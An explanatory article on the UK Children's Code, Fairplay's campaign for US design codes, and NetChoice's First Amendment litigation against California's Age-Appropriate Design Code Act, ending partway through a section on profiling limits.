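# Fairplay, age-appropriate design codes and the NetChoice lawsuits against them

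## What is an age-appropriate design code, and how did Fairplay come to campaign for one?

An age-appropriate design code is a set of rules requiring online services to build in privacy and safety protections for children if children are likely to use them. The United Kingdom introduced the first one in 2020, and California passed the first such US law in 2022. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group based in Boston, has campaigned for these laws in the United States since 2021. NetChoice, a trade association of large technology companies, has challenged them in court, and judges have blocked all or part of the California law on constitutional grounds since September 2023.

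### The UK code

The UK code grew out of the Data Protection Act 2018, which implements the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, in Britain. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords and founder of the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, sponsored the amendment that required the data protection regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write a code for services children use. The code took effect on September 2, 2020, and companies had until September 2, 2021, to conform. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

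The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) sets out 15 standards. The first, taken from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, is that the best interests of the child should be a primary consideration in designing a service. The ICO interprets those interests to include freedom of expression, access to information and play, as well as safety from exploitation. The code's stated aim is to protect children within the digital world rather than keep them out of it.

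Most of the other standards are more concrete. Settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default. Location tracking must be off by default, and a child must see an obvious sign whenever it is on. Profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, interests or behavior, must also be off by default. Companies may not use "nudge techniques", such as a prominent "yes" button beside a faint "no", to lead children into giving up data or privacy protections.

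The code applies to any app, game, website or connected toy that processes personal data and that under-18s in the UK are likely to use, even if it isn't aimed at them. It therefore covers general social networks. Because these have users of all ages, the third standard requires companies either to establish users' ages with a level of certainty that fits the risks of the data processing or to give every user the protections meant for children. California later copied this requirement almost word for word.

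The code is not a new law, and Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner who issued it, described its standards as flexible and said they "do not ban or specifically prescribe". A company that ignores the code breaks the law only if it also breaches the GDPR or related rules, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when deciding whether it has. For serious breaches, the ICO could fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

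The ICO was slow to issue fines. On February 5, 2026, more than four years after the transition period ended, it fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. MediaLab had no measures for checking age and had processed the data of under-13s without parental consent or another lawful basis. 5Rights Foundation's *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children's Code* called the action "long-overdue". Later that month, the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million (*Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures*, 2026).

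### What platforms changed

Large platforms had changed their products well before any fine, many in the months around September 2021. In *Age-Appropriate Design Code Mandates*, Elvy (2024) credits the code with several of these changes. YouTube made uploads by 13-to-17-year-olds private by default and turned off autoplay for minors, and Google disabled its location history feature for children. In July 2021, Instagram began placing new users under 16 (under 18 in some countries) in private accounts. TikTok stopped sending push notifications after 9 p.m. to users aged 13 to 15 and after 10 p.m. to those aged 16 and 17.

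The fullest count comes from *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024) by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO. Wood searched media coverage and the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes meant to improve children's privacy or safety. He found 128 between 2017 and early 2024, with a peak of 42 in 2021. Of those 42, 25 were "by default" changes, which protect a child without anyone having to act. The changes from 2017 to 2020 were more often optional tools.

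The timing of the changes fits the code, but the evidence that the code caused them is indirect. Only five of the announcements Wood collected mentioned any legislation. Four referred to the EU's Digital Services Act and one to an EU directive on audiovisual media, and none named the UK code. Wood also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why, but only eight replied, with limited information. He inferred the link from when the changes came and how closely they matched the code's standards. That inference is reasonable for a private-by-default setting introduced weeks before the deadline, but much weaker for a change such as a new comment filter.

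A second count has the same difficulty, to a greater degree. In *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, Mootz and Blocker (2024), working for the research organization Children and Screens, found 91 changes across YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon Marketplace and Google Search between May 2018 and September 2023. They describe the changes as "catalyzed by the Code" but write that their report does not confirm direct causality. The first change they list, an Instagram comment filter, dates from May 2018, the year before the ICO published even a draft. The period also includes the passage of the California law, which could have prompted some of the later changes.

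Neither count is wholly independent of campaigners for design codes. The research center that published Wood's report is a joint venture of the London School of Economics (LSE) and 5Rights, and both 5Rights and Children and Screens supported the California bill. These ties are no reason to doubt the individual changes, which anyone can check against the companies' announcements, but they are a reason for some caution about the claim that the code caused them.

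Wood's follow-up study, summarized in LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026), recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. At the four largest companies, the biggest category of changes shifted from default settings to tools such as parental controls. In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, Posos Devrani (2026) argues that this shift dilutes the code's central idea, because a parent has to find, understand and switch on a tool before it protects anyone. The shift may also have happened because these companies had already made the obvious default changes. Posos Devrani also points out that counts of changes cannot show whether children are safer.

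### Fairplay and Designed with Kids in Mind

Fairplay, formerly the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, had by 2021 spent more than 20 years as a watchdog over companies that market to children. Fairplay (2021) announced the new name on June 23, 2021, explaining that the old one no longer reflected its advocacy, which had moved on to digital marketing. It was then trying to stop Facebook from releasing a version of Instagram for kids. In the same announcement, it said it was preparing a major campaign for US rules similar to the UK code, which would not be enforced for another ten weeks.

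Fairplay also wanted Congress to update the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the 1998 federal law that gives parents control over the data companies collect from their children. COPPA protects only children under 13, and on general-audience services it applies only when the company actually knows a user is that young, which gives companies some reason not to find out. The UK code also covers teenagers, and it applies to services children are likely to use, so a company cannot avoid it by not asking users' ages.

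The Oak Foundation provided the money through its program on preventing child sexual abuse. Fairplay said the grant was $1 million. It also said it had spent several months recruiting organizations, building support in Congress and preparing experts and parents to speak for the campaign.

The campaign, Designed with Kids in Mind, launched on December 2, 2021. Fairplay's *Leading Advocates Launch Push For Design Code To Protect Kids Online* (2021) lists its partners as Accountable Tech, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Center for Humane Technology, Common Sense, ParentsTogether, the anti-sexual-violence organization RAINN, and Exposure Labs, which made the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. The coalition's demands were federal. It wanted new rules from the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces COPPA, and it backed three bills in Congress:

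- S. 1628, the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act
- S. 2918, the KIDS Act (short for Kids Internet Design and Safety)
- H.R. 4801, the PRIVCY Act (short for Protecting the Information of our Vulnerable Children and Youth)

Together the bills would have extended federal privacy protection to teenagers and made children's best interests a primary design consideration, as in the UK.

Fairplay's central argument, made in *Designing tech with kids in mind, once and for all*, was that the dangers children meet online "are just design choices". A company that built a risky feature can build it differently, and a legislature can require it to. The coalition said that autoplay lengthens children's screen time, which it linked to lost sleep and mental health problems, and that location tracking makes it easier for strangers to find and contact children. It also said that prompts to share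 lead to lost privacy and raise the risk of sexual predation and identity theft, and that algorithmic recommendations can expose children to pornography, racist material and content about self-harm.

The argument is stronger for some of these features than for others. A location setting poses the same risk whatever anyone posts, and autoplay extends viewing whatever the video is. But with recommendations, the harm the coalition described comes from the material a child sees, so a rule against that harm is hard to separate from a rule about content. Whether a rule regulates content matters little under British data protection law, but much of the later litigation in the United States depended on it, because the First Amendment limits how government may regulate speech.

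### Who was behind the California bill

The first US design code was a California bill, AB 2273, written by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks, a Democrat, and Jordan Cunningham, a Republican, rather than by Fairplay. Its sponsor, which in California means the outside group that promotes a bill, was Kidron's 5Rights Foundation, according to the legislature's records and the foundation's *California Passes Landmark Child Data Protection Law, Setting Global Trend*.

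Fairplay's documented role in the California bill was public support. *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022), an April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Fairplay as one of 40 registered supporters, along with several of its coalition partners and the gaming company Roblox. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed the bill, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it unless it was amended. A month later, in *Josh Golin statement regarding California Age Appropriate Design Code* (2022), Fairplay's executive director urged the Assembly to pass the bill, arguing that a duty to design for children's wellbeing would work better than "playing whack-a-mole" with one harm after another. When Fairplay wrote that it had helped craft legislation, it meant bills in Congress.

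The Assembly unanimously gave the bill final approval on August 30, 2022, according to Reed Smith's *California legislature approves strict online privacy rules for children*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 15. Wicks called the design code "a game changer" in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children's Online Data and Privacy* (2022). The bill's main duties were to begin on July 1, 2024.

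### What the California Act requires

The California Legislature's *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2022), referred to here as the California Act, covers businesses whose online service, product or feature is "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. A service meets that test if it is reasonable to expect children to use it, judging by six indicators:

- it is directed to children as COPPA defines that term
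- reliable evidence about its audience shows that a significant number of children routinely use it
- it carries advertisements marketed to children
- it is substantially similar to a service that a significant number of children routinely use
- it has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities who appeal to them
- the company's own research shows that children make up a significant part of the audience

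The Act does not cover broadband or telecommunications services, or the delivery or use of a physical product. The physical product exclusion seems to leave out connected toys, which the UK code covers.

Before offering a new service that children are likely to use, a business must complete a Data Protection Impact Assessment, a report that identifies the risks its data practices pose to children. The assessment must address whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, contacts or conduct, and whether algorithms or targeted advertising could harm them. It must also cover features that prolong use, such as autoplay, notifications and rewards for time spent. The business must then make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks before children gain access, and review the assessment every two years. The state's Attorney General can require the business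 to provide a copy within five business days, but the public cannot see it.

A business must either estimate the age of its child users, with a reasonable certainty that matches the risks of its data practices, or give all users the privacy protections meant for children. The bill as introduced required businesses to "establish" age. Estimation is a looser standard than age verification, which requires proof such as an identity document. A business may not use data it gathers to estimate age for anything else, or keep it longer than the estimate requires.

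Default privacy settings for children must be highly protective unless the business can show a compelling reason that a different default serves children's best interests. Privacy information, terms of service and community standards must be concise, prominent and written in language suited to the children likely to use the service, and the business must enforce the standards it publishes. If the service lets a parent or anyone else monitor a child's activity or location, it must give the child an obvious signal while that is happening. The business must also give children accessible tools for exercising their privacy rights and reporting concerns.

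**Data use and profiling.** A business may not use a child's personal information in ways it knows, or has reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or well-being. Unless it has a compelling reason grounded in children's best interests, it also may not collect, sell, share or keep information it does not need to provide the service the child is actively using, or use information for a purpose other than the original one. It may profile a child by default only with appropriate safeguards, and only if the requested service needs it or the business can show the same kind of compelling reason. Precise location data is off limits by default unless strictly necessary, and then only for as long as necessary.

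A **dark pattern** is an interface designed or manipulated so that it substantially impairs a user's free choice. The Act bans businesses from using dark patterns to lead children to provide more personal information than the service can reasonably be expected to need, give up privacy protections, or do anything the business knows or has reason to know is materially detrimental to them.

The resemblance to the UK code is deliberate, and the legislature wrote that businesses may look to British guidance. As introduced, the bill would have required companies to consider children's best interests and to put their privacy, safety and well-being ahead of commercial interests. In the final Act, that language appears only in the legislature's findings, as something companies "should" do, though the operative text still uses "best interests" as the test for exceptions.

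Enforcement also works differently. Only the Attorney General can sue, and a business in substantial compliance with the impact assessment duties first gets 90 days to fix a violation. Penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each intentional one. The Act sets no overall ceiling, so a single negligent violation affecting a million children in California could cost a company up to $2.5 billion. Terms such as "best interests" and "detrimental", which serve as flexible guidance in the UK, determine in California whether a company owes these penalties.

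### The legal terms

NetChoice sued to block the Act in December 2022. The group's members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the latest ruling in the case from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. When NetChoice sued, several of these companies had already adapted their products to the UK code.

The rulings rely on a few terms of American constitutional law. A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while the court decides the case. A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid in general, whereas an as-applied challenge attacks only its use against particular parties. A content-based law treats speech differently according to its subject or message. Such laws must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling state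 interest. Intermediate scrutiny is the easier test for laws that restrict speech without regard to its content. A law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not make clear to people what it forbids. Severability is whether the valid parts of a law can stand once a court has removed an invalid part.

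## Does making companies assess risks to children regulate their speech?

In the first round of *NetChoice v. Bonta*, two courts found that California's assessment requirement does regulate companies' speech. A federal district court blocked the entire California Act in September 2023, and in August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept the assessment requirement blocked. Fairplay had argued that the assessment was an ordinary business filing, like the reports companies already make on workplace injuries or toxic chemicals. The Ninth Circuit distinguished it from those reports because a company completing the assessment has to form an opinion about which content could harm children and then plan to reduce their exposure to it.

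### NetChoice's complaint

NetChoice says that its members want to promote free speech and free enterprise online. On December 14, 2022, it sued Rob Bonta, the California Attorney General. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) contains six claims:

- the Act violates the First Amendment
- it violates the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, because the Attorney General can demand a company's assessments and the company has no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker
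- it is unconstitutionally vague
- it places an undue burden on commerce between the states
- COPPA overrides it
- Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what others post, also overrides it

The court decided this stage of the case on the First Amendment claim. NetChoice argued that the assessment is compelled speech because a company has to write a document it would not otherwise write. NetChoice also called the requirement a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, because the company has to write the assessment before offering a new feature.

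NetChoice's broadest objection was that the Act would press companies to serve as "roving censors". The Act does not define "harmful" or "material detriment", so a company has to guess what the Attorney General will consider harmful. NetChoice calculated that penalties for even negligent errors could exceed $20 billion. Companies would therefore list remote risks and hide or remove lawful material. A company might have to document that photographs of the war in Ukraine could make children anxious, or that recommending the next episode of a cartoon could harm a child struggling to focus on homework.

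NetChoice also quoted the technology journalist Mike Masnick, who expected to need assessments for his site's comment system, podcast, search function and T-shirt sales. A small publication would need them only if it met one of the Act's size tests, such as sharing data from at least 100,000 visitors a year or earning more than half its revenue from data. The New York Times raised a similar concern about news sites in a brief filed with the Student Press Law Center, which supports student journalists. Student Press Law Center's *Amicus brief in NetChoice v. Bonta (N.D. Calif., 2023)* (2023) summarizes their argument that the Act violates the rights of publishers and young readers.

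### The 2023 injunction

Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted NetChoice a preliminary injunction on September 18, 2023. A law that restricts only conduct, with no significant element of expression, gets no First Amendment review. California argued that its Act was such a law because it regulated how businesses collect and use children's data. Freeman rejected that argument in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), relying heavily on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision.

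*Sorrell* concerned a Vermont law restricting the sale, disclosure and use of records that showed which drugs individual doctors prescribed. Drug manufacturers used the records to aim their sales pitches at particular doctors. The Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that creating and sharing information is speech. It added that even if the records were only a commodity, Vermont had regulated speech by limiting who could use them and for what purpose.

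California replied that *Sorrell* gives businesses no right to collect data from people. Freeman agreed, but said this was a separate question from whether a law restricting data regulates speech. She was also troubled that the California Act covers some for-profit companies but no nonprofits or government bodies, because the Vermont law had also singled out particular speakers.

California said the impact assessment only makes a business consider whether features such as nudges might harm children. Freeman answered briefly that this requirement "facially requires a business to express its ideas and analysis about likely harm".

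Freeman found it hard to tell whether the Act regulated only commercial speech, which does no more than propose a transaction. She assumed that it did and applied the intermediate scrutiny used for such speech, rather than the strict scrutiny NetChoice had asked for. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. She accepted that protecting children's well-being is a substantial interest and that California had evidence of real harm.

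The assessment requirement failed because Freeman thought it would do too little. California's expert, Jenny Radesky, had testified that companies tend to remove dangerous features only after someone is hurt. Her example was a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which the company dropped after reports linked it to reckless driving by teenagers. But the Act requires companies to assess risks from their "data management practices", and Freeman held that this does not cover product design. She also found that the Act does not require companies to carry out the mitigation plans they write. A stricter duty would have met that objection, but it would also have strengthened NetChoice's censorship claim.

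Freeman found that the other provisions NetChoice challenged probably failed as well. She then blocked the whole Act, mainly because a company's 90-day chance to fix violations depends on the assessment.

### Fairplay's answer

California appealed, arguing that the Act's provisions "neutrally regulate economic activity", according to Tech Policy Press' *Reviewing Amicus Briefs Filed in Appeal of California Age Appropriate Design Code*. On December 20, Fairplay (2023) filed an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, supporting California. It had also supported the state as an amicus in the district court, with a partly different group of allies.

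Ten other organizations signed the appeal brief:

- 5Rights Foundation, which had sponsored the bill
- Accountable Tech
- Becca Schmill Foundation
- Beyond the Screen
- Center for Digital Democracy
- Children and Screens
- Children's Advocacy Institute
- Common Sense
- Design It For Us
- Tyler Clementi Foundation

Two Facebook whistleblowers also signed. Arturo Béjar had been responsible for the product and engineering side of child safety at the company, and Frances Haugen had been a product manager working on its algorithms.

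The signatories said that the Act regulates "data capitalism", a system in which companies profit by extracting personal data and selling services based on it. They wrote that big technology companies are "not in the market of speech". This describes how the companies make money, but it does not settle whether the Act regulates speech, because a company can both sell data about its users and publish speech to them.

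The comparison with other regulation is a better argument. Fairplay pointed out that the GDPR and privacy laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already require impact assessments, and that no court had held those laws unconstitutional as restrictions on speech. It then listed 24 reporting duties, nearly all federal. For example, employers must record workplace injuries, factories must report releases of toxic chemicals, drug companies must report side effects, and airlines must report long delays on the tarmac. A second table listed nine federal labeling and warning rules for products such as food, pesticides and alcohol. Fairplay warned that if California's assessment requirement was unconstitutional, the same reasoning could "swallow up" nutrition labels and financial reporting.

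Fairplay also argued that *Sorrell* did not support Freeman's conclusion. The Supreme Court in that case described HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, as "a more coherent policy" than Vermont's. HIPAA restricts how organizations use and disclose health information and requires them to analyze risks, so Fairplay reasoned that the California Act could do the same. The comparison supports the Act's limits on data use more than its impact assessment, because a hospital analyzing the security of its records does not have to judge whether anyone's speech is harmful.

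Fairplay's fallback argument relied on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a rule requiring lawyers to disclose certain facts about their fees in advertisements. *Zauderer* allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures under a test much easier to meet than intermediate scrutiny. Fairplay said that courts had since applied *Zauderer* broadly to uphold regulation. To benefit from it, though, California had to show that a company's view of what might harm children is factual and uncontroversial.

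The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also supported California. EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta (CAADC)* summarizes its district court brief, in which the group said that the Act does not require companies to remove or demote any particular content, and that a company could show users whatever it liked as long as it did not misuse children's data to do so.

### The case against the assessment

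NetChoice's February 2024 reply called the Act "one of the most expansive efforts to censor online speech" since the internet began, as quoted in MediaPost's *California Design Code Censors Speech, 'Masquerades' As Privacy Law, Tech Group Argues*. The language is extreme, but the argument is serious. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". California therefore could not ban children from reading upsetting news or discussions of depression. Under the Act, it would not need a ban, because it could make companies decide what is harmful and plan to keep children away from it, under threat of large penalties.

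NetChoice's complaint cites *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court applied a heavy presumption against "informal censorship" meant to protect young people's morals. On this view, the Act can be censorship even though it never orders a company to delete anything.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) agreed with NetChoice about the assessment but wanted a narrower ruling. In announcing its amicus brief, the ACLU (2024) said that the duty to find and eliminate the risk of "potentially harmful" content could lead platforms to tighten their moderation or refuse to publish some material. But it accepted that a legislature may limit how companies collect, use and share the data they gather in exchange for a service, and may require the most private settings by default. It also accepted factual disclosures, such as telling users that a service is tracking their location,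 when these prevent deception or help consumers choose. The ACLU distinguishes rules that depend on the content of speech from rules that don't, so its position is compatible with much of what design codes do.

### Why the Ninth Circuit ruled against the assessment

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled on August 16, 2024, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, the panel first had to decide whether it could judge the assessment across all its applications. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided that July, the Supreme Court had said that a facial challenge to a law regulating speech succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The panel found that the assessment raises the same problem every time, because any covered business offering a new service has to ask whether children might encounter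 harmful material there, even if it concludes that they won't.

One reason the court gave for applying the First Amendment was that the assessment compels speech by making a business give an opinion on potential harm to children. California said the reports were confidential, but the court noted that the First Amendment can protect people from forced disclosure even when only the government sees what they disclose.

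The court's second reason was that the Act "deputizes" companies as censors for the state. It compared the Act to the Dallas law in *Interstate Circuit v. City of Dallas* (1968), which required cinemas to tell the government whether films were suitable for children. California objected that the duty to mitigate risks does not mention content. The court replied that the Act defines those risks through the factors in the assessment, which do mention content.

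California had also suggested that a company could analyze the risk without deciding what material is harmful. The court tested this with the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more content about them because of profiling. The company cannot tell whether the extra content is a risk until it decides which content about eating disorders is harmful.

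The Ninth Circuit then applied strict scrutiny, a stricter standard than Freeman had used. It held that the assessments are not commercial speech, because they are not advertisements and require companies to give opinions on "highly controversial issues of public concern", including opinions about what other people post. It also held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because a company's view of how its service might expose children to harmful content is not purely factual and uncontroversial.

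The court assumed that California has a compelling interest in protecting children from unwanted material such as videos promoting self-harm. It still thought the assessment requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny, because the state had less restrictive options. California could encourage companies to offer voluntary content filters, teach parents and children to use them, and enforce existing criminal laws. The opinion cites no evidence that these would protect children as well as the assessment would, but under strict scrutiny California had to show that they would not.

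The court also found the assessment badly tailored. It read five of the eight factors as concerning the risk that children will come across potentially harmful content, and it found the factors on design features and sensitive data too general to show businesses which practices are harmful. Drawing on the ACLU's brief, the court noted that the requirement could apply to online mental health communities, reporting on school shootings and a teenager's own post about a breakup.

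The two courts disagreed about whether companies must carry out their mitigation plans. Freeman had faulted the Act because they need not, whereas the Ninth Circuit said that it "unquestionably requires" them to mitigate the risk. The Act requires a business to "create a timed plan to mitigate or eliminate the risk" before children gain access, which could support either reading. If Freeman was right, the censorship argument is weaker, but the objection to compelled opinions remains.

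The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction against the assessment and the provisions that refer to it, and returned the rest of the dispute to Freeman. The ACLU of Northern California said in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* that the court had recognized that several other provisions were "likely constitutional". That overstates the ruling, in which the court said only that the record was too thin to decide.

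### Does Fairplay's comparison hold up?

Unlike the assessment, most of the filings on Fairplay's list record facts, such as whether a worker was injured or a plane sat on the tarmac for more than three hours. The Ninth Circuit similarly contrasted the assessment with a rule under California's general privacy law that makes large businesses report how many requests they receive to delete or correct personal data. That was an easy comparison. The same law also calls for regular risk assessments, which involve more judgment than counting requests, but the opinion mentions them only in passing.

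The line between fact and opinion does not explain every case, however. At least four of the filings Fairplay listed call for judgment or planning:

- public companies describe their risk factors in annual reports to investors
- facilities that store oil plan for a worst-case spill
- manufacturers report products that may pose a substantial hazard
- large banks explain how they would respond to their own financial distress

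These are more like an impact assessment than an injury log is. If requiring a company to predict harm were always unconstitutional, all four could be struck down.

They differ from the California assessment in the kind of harm they address. An oil company's plan is meant to keep oil out of the water, and nobody has a constitutional right to spill oil, whereas a plan to reduce children's exposure to harmful content is meant to reduce the speech that reaches them, most of which is lawful. The Ninth Circuit made this distinction when it said that requiring companies to measure and disclose some types of risk "might not create a problem". None of the 33 rules in Fairplay's two tables requires a company to judge the speech it carries, so the comparison fails on the point where California most needed it.

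A partial answer to the court is that a company could reduce the risk in the eating disorder example by turning off personalized recommendations for all children. That would change how the company uses data without requiring it to sort good content from bad. But the Act does not limit companies to such measures, and a company would still have to consider harmful content to complete the assessment.

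The comparison fits other parts of the assessment better. A company can report whether autoplay and notifications keep children on its service for longer, or what sensitive data it collects, without giving an opinion on anyone's speech. The court's treatment of "harmful contacts" as a matter of content is also questionable, because a setting that lets strangers message children is risky whatever videos the service hosts. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether an assessment limited to features that prolong use or to the collection of sensitive data would be constitutional.

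## Which other parts of California's law can be enforced?

California can now enforce roughly half of the Act. It can require companies to estimate their child users' ages or give all users the protections children get, to make children's settings private by default, and to limit how they collect children's precise locations. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against the whole Act but kept the limits on profiling, other data use and dark patterns blocked because their key terms were too vague. The impact assessment requirement is still blocked under the 2024 ruling. Every ruling so far concerns a preliminary injunction, so none of this is final.

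### Moody and the second injunction

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate content, the Supreme Court set out two steps for a facial challenge under the First Amendment. A court first works out the full range of activities the law covers and the companies or people it applies to. It then decides which of those applications are unconstitutional and weighs them against the rest. A law that wrongly restricted ten news sites but properly regulated a thousand payment apps would probably survive a facial challenge, although the ten sites could still challenge the law as applied to them.

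Judge Freeman issued her first injunction before *Moody*, without this analysis. NetChoice had focused on social media companies and others that publish content, but the Act covers many other kinds of business. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit said that most of the provisions apart from the assessment "do not necessarily impact protected speech in all or even most applications". It sent them back to Freeman for a fuller factual record.

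NetChoice returned and argued that the definition of a covered service was itself content-based. If so, every duty that depended on the definition would be suspect in every application, making such a record almost unnecessary. NetChoice added as-applied claims to its complaint, but it gave them only one sentence in its motion, and Freeman denied the motion on those claims.

Freeman accepted the new theory on March 13, 2025, and again blocked the whole Act in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She applied strict scrutiny and held that California could protect children by vigorously enforcing existing, less restrictive rules. As an alternative to blocking the whole Act, she blocked seven provisions individually: age estimation, four limits on data use, the dark patterns ban and the duty to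 enforce published policies. She thought NetChoice was unlikely to win on COPPA, Section 230 or interstate commerce, partly because the two sides had argued those points in little depth.

California appealed in April 2025, and the case went to the same three Ninth Circuit judges who had ruled in 2024.

### Which services does the Act cover?

The Act lists six indicators that children are likely to use a service. Two depend on audience data, and others depend at least partly on what the service shows, such as cartoons or advertisements marketed to children.

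NetChoice argued that applying these indicators means judging content, because what a service offers largely determines who uses it. California replied that the definition only identifies which businesses have duties under the Act and regulates nothing by itself. It listed services that children can use but that aren't mainly publishers, including Lyft, Ticketmaster, Venmo and Peloton.

The Act can cover a company without anyone looking at its content. For example, it would cover a ride-sharing company whose records showed that many 16- and 17-year-olds regularly book rides. The Act might also cover a new cartoon site with no audience data, but only because someone had looked at the site and seen cartoons that interest children. If the site's own research later showed that children made up much of its audience, the Act would cover it without anyone considering the cartoons.

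The Ninth Circuit agreed that meeting any one indicator is enough for a service to be covered. One of the six covers services similar to those that many children routinely use, and that indicator would be pointless if a service had to meet all six. The definition therefore doesn't raise the same First Amendment problem for every business, so NetChoice had to show how the problematic applications compared with the others, which it had not done. The court admitted that nothing in the record showed whether many children use ride-sharing apps, but it counted this against NetChoice, which had the burden of proof.

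The audience indicators do not seem to target any subject or message. NetChoice is right that a cartoon site attracts children because of its cartoons, but the Act would impose the same duties on a payment app with an equally young audience. The indicator that mentions cartoons and celebrities is more vulnerable to challenge, and the court left open whether it targets expression.

The court placed a very heavy burden on NetChoice. The judges acknowledged that it might be "unrealistic" to canvass every service a broad law covers. A law could therefore survive a facial challenge partly because it covers so much. The judges responded that NetChoice could have brought an as-applied challenge on behalf of particular members. Such a challenge would be easier to prove, but a win would protect fewer companies.

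### Does estimating age restrict speech?

In 2023, Freeman objected to age estimation mainly because she thought the checks would create "friction" that discouraged people from using lawful sites, and that companies would collect more personal information, such as face scans, to protect privacy.

Fairplay replied in its December 2023 brief that people already put up with friction online. European rules make sites ask for consent to cookies, and banks ask customers for one-time passwords. NetChoice's own members make users identify bicycles in pictures to prove they are human, or watch advertisements before a video. These examples show that a delay does not necessarily drive people away. They are weaker evidence about anonymity, because identifying a bicycle doesn't reveal who someone is, and a bank already knows its customers.

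On data collection, Fairplay pointed to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method from the 1980s that lets someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. A user could prove that she is over 18 without giving the site her name or birth date. The computer scientist Serge Egelman had described the method in evidence for California. Zero-knowledge proofs would limit what the site learns, but someone would still have to establish the user's age, so some of the data collection would move elsewhere.

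Fairplay also argued that large platforms already have the data they need, because they sell advertising aimed at particular age groups. It cited an internal Meta chart estimating Instagram's reach among 11-to-13-year-olds. This argument is good against a company that tracks its users closely but weaker against a site without accounts. Even Meta's chart describes age groups and doesn't show that Meta knows a particular user is 12.

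NetChoice says the Act would in practice force companies to verify ages and collect sensitive documents from all users, including adults. It says this would be especially dangerous for minors, whom it calls the main targets of cybercriminals. The worry about adults is reasonable, because a company may have to check everyone to find out which users are children, and such checks make it harder to read or post anonymously.

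In her second ruling, Freeman found that age estimation limits speech because its purpose is to decide what content suits each age. California answered that estimating age is not speech. It said any effect on speech comes from the protections that then apply, about half of which NetChoice had not challenged.

The Ninth Circuit found nothing in the wording of the age-estimation provision that restricts content. A company can avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children, and can then publish whatever it likes. The judges also faulted Freeman for assuming that estimation always requires new data, since California had offered evidence of methods that do not.

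NetChoice relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a 2025 Supreme Court case about a Texas law requiring visitors to pornography sites to verify their age. The Supreme Court recognized that age verification places some burden on adults' access to speech. The Ninth Circuit thought this did not help NetChoice much, because the California Act does not make age estimation a condition of seeing content.

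Giving every user the protections meant for children is easiest while the limits on data use are blocked. For now, a company that does this mainly has to give adults private default settings, clear terms and limits on location tracking. If the ban on default profiling took effect again, the company would also have to stop profiling adults by default unless an exception applied, which could be expensive for a business that depends on targeted advertising.

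The age provision could still be defeated over the meaning of "data management practices". Companies must estimate age with a certainty that matches the risks from these practices. The blocked assessment requirement uses the same phrase, and there the risks include harmful content. If the phrase means the same thing in the age provision, a company might have to judge content before deciding how carefully to estimate age. But the age provision does not refer to the assessment, so the phrase may have its ordinary meaning. The Ninth Circuit asked Freeman to decide.

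### Why the limits on data use were too vague

Fairplay argued that companies use profiling to learn what makes children vulnerable and make money from it. It cited reporting that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". It also cited a 2019 investigation by the Guardian and the Danish Broadcasting Corporation, which found that Facebook had labeled 740,000 children as interested in gambling and 940,000 as interested in alcohol. In Fairplay's own research, 43% of teenagers who identified as LGBTQ+ and 35% of those who did not received friend recommendations or requests involving strangers several times a day.

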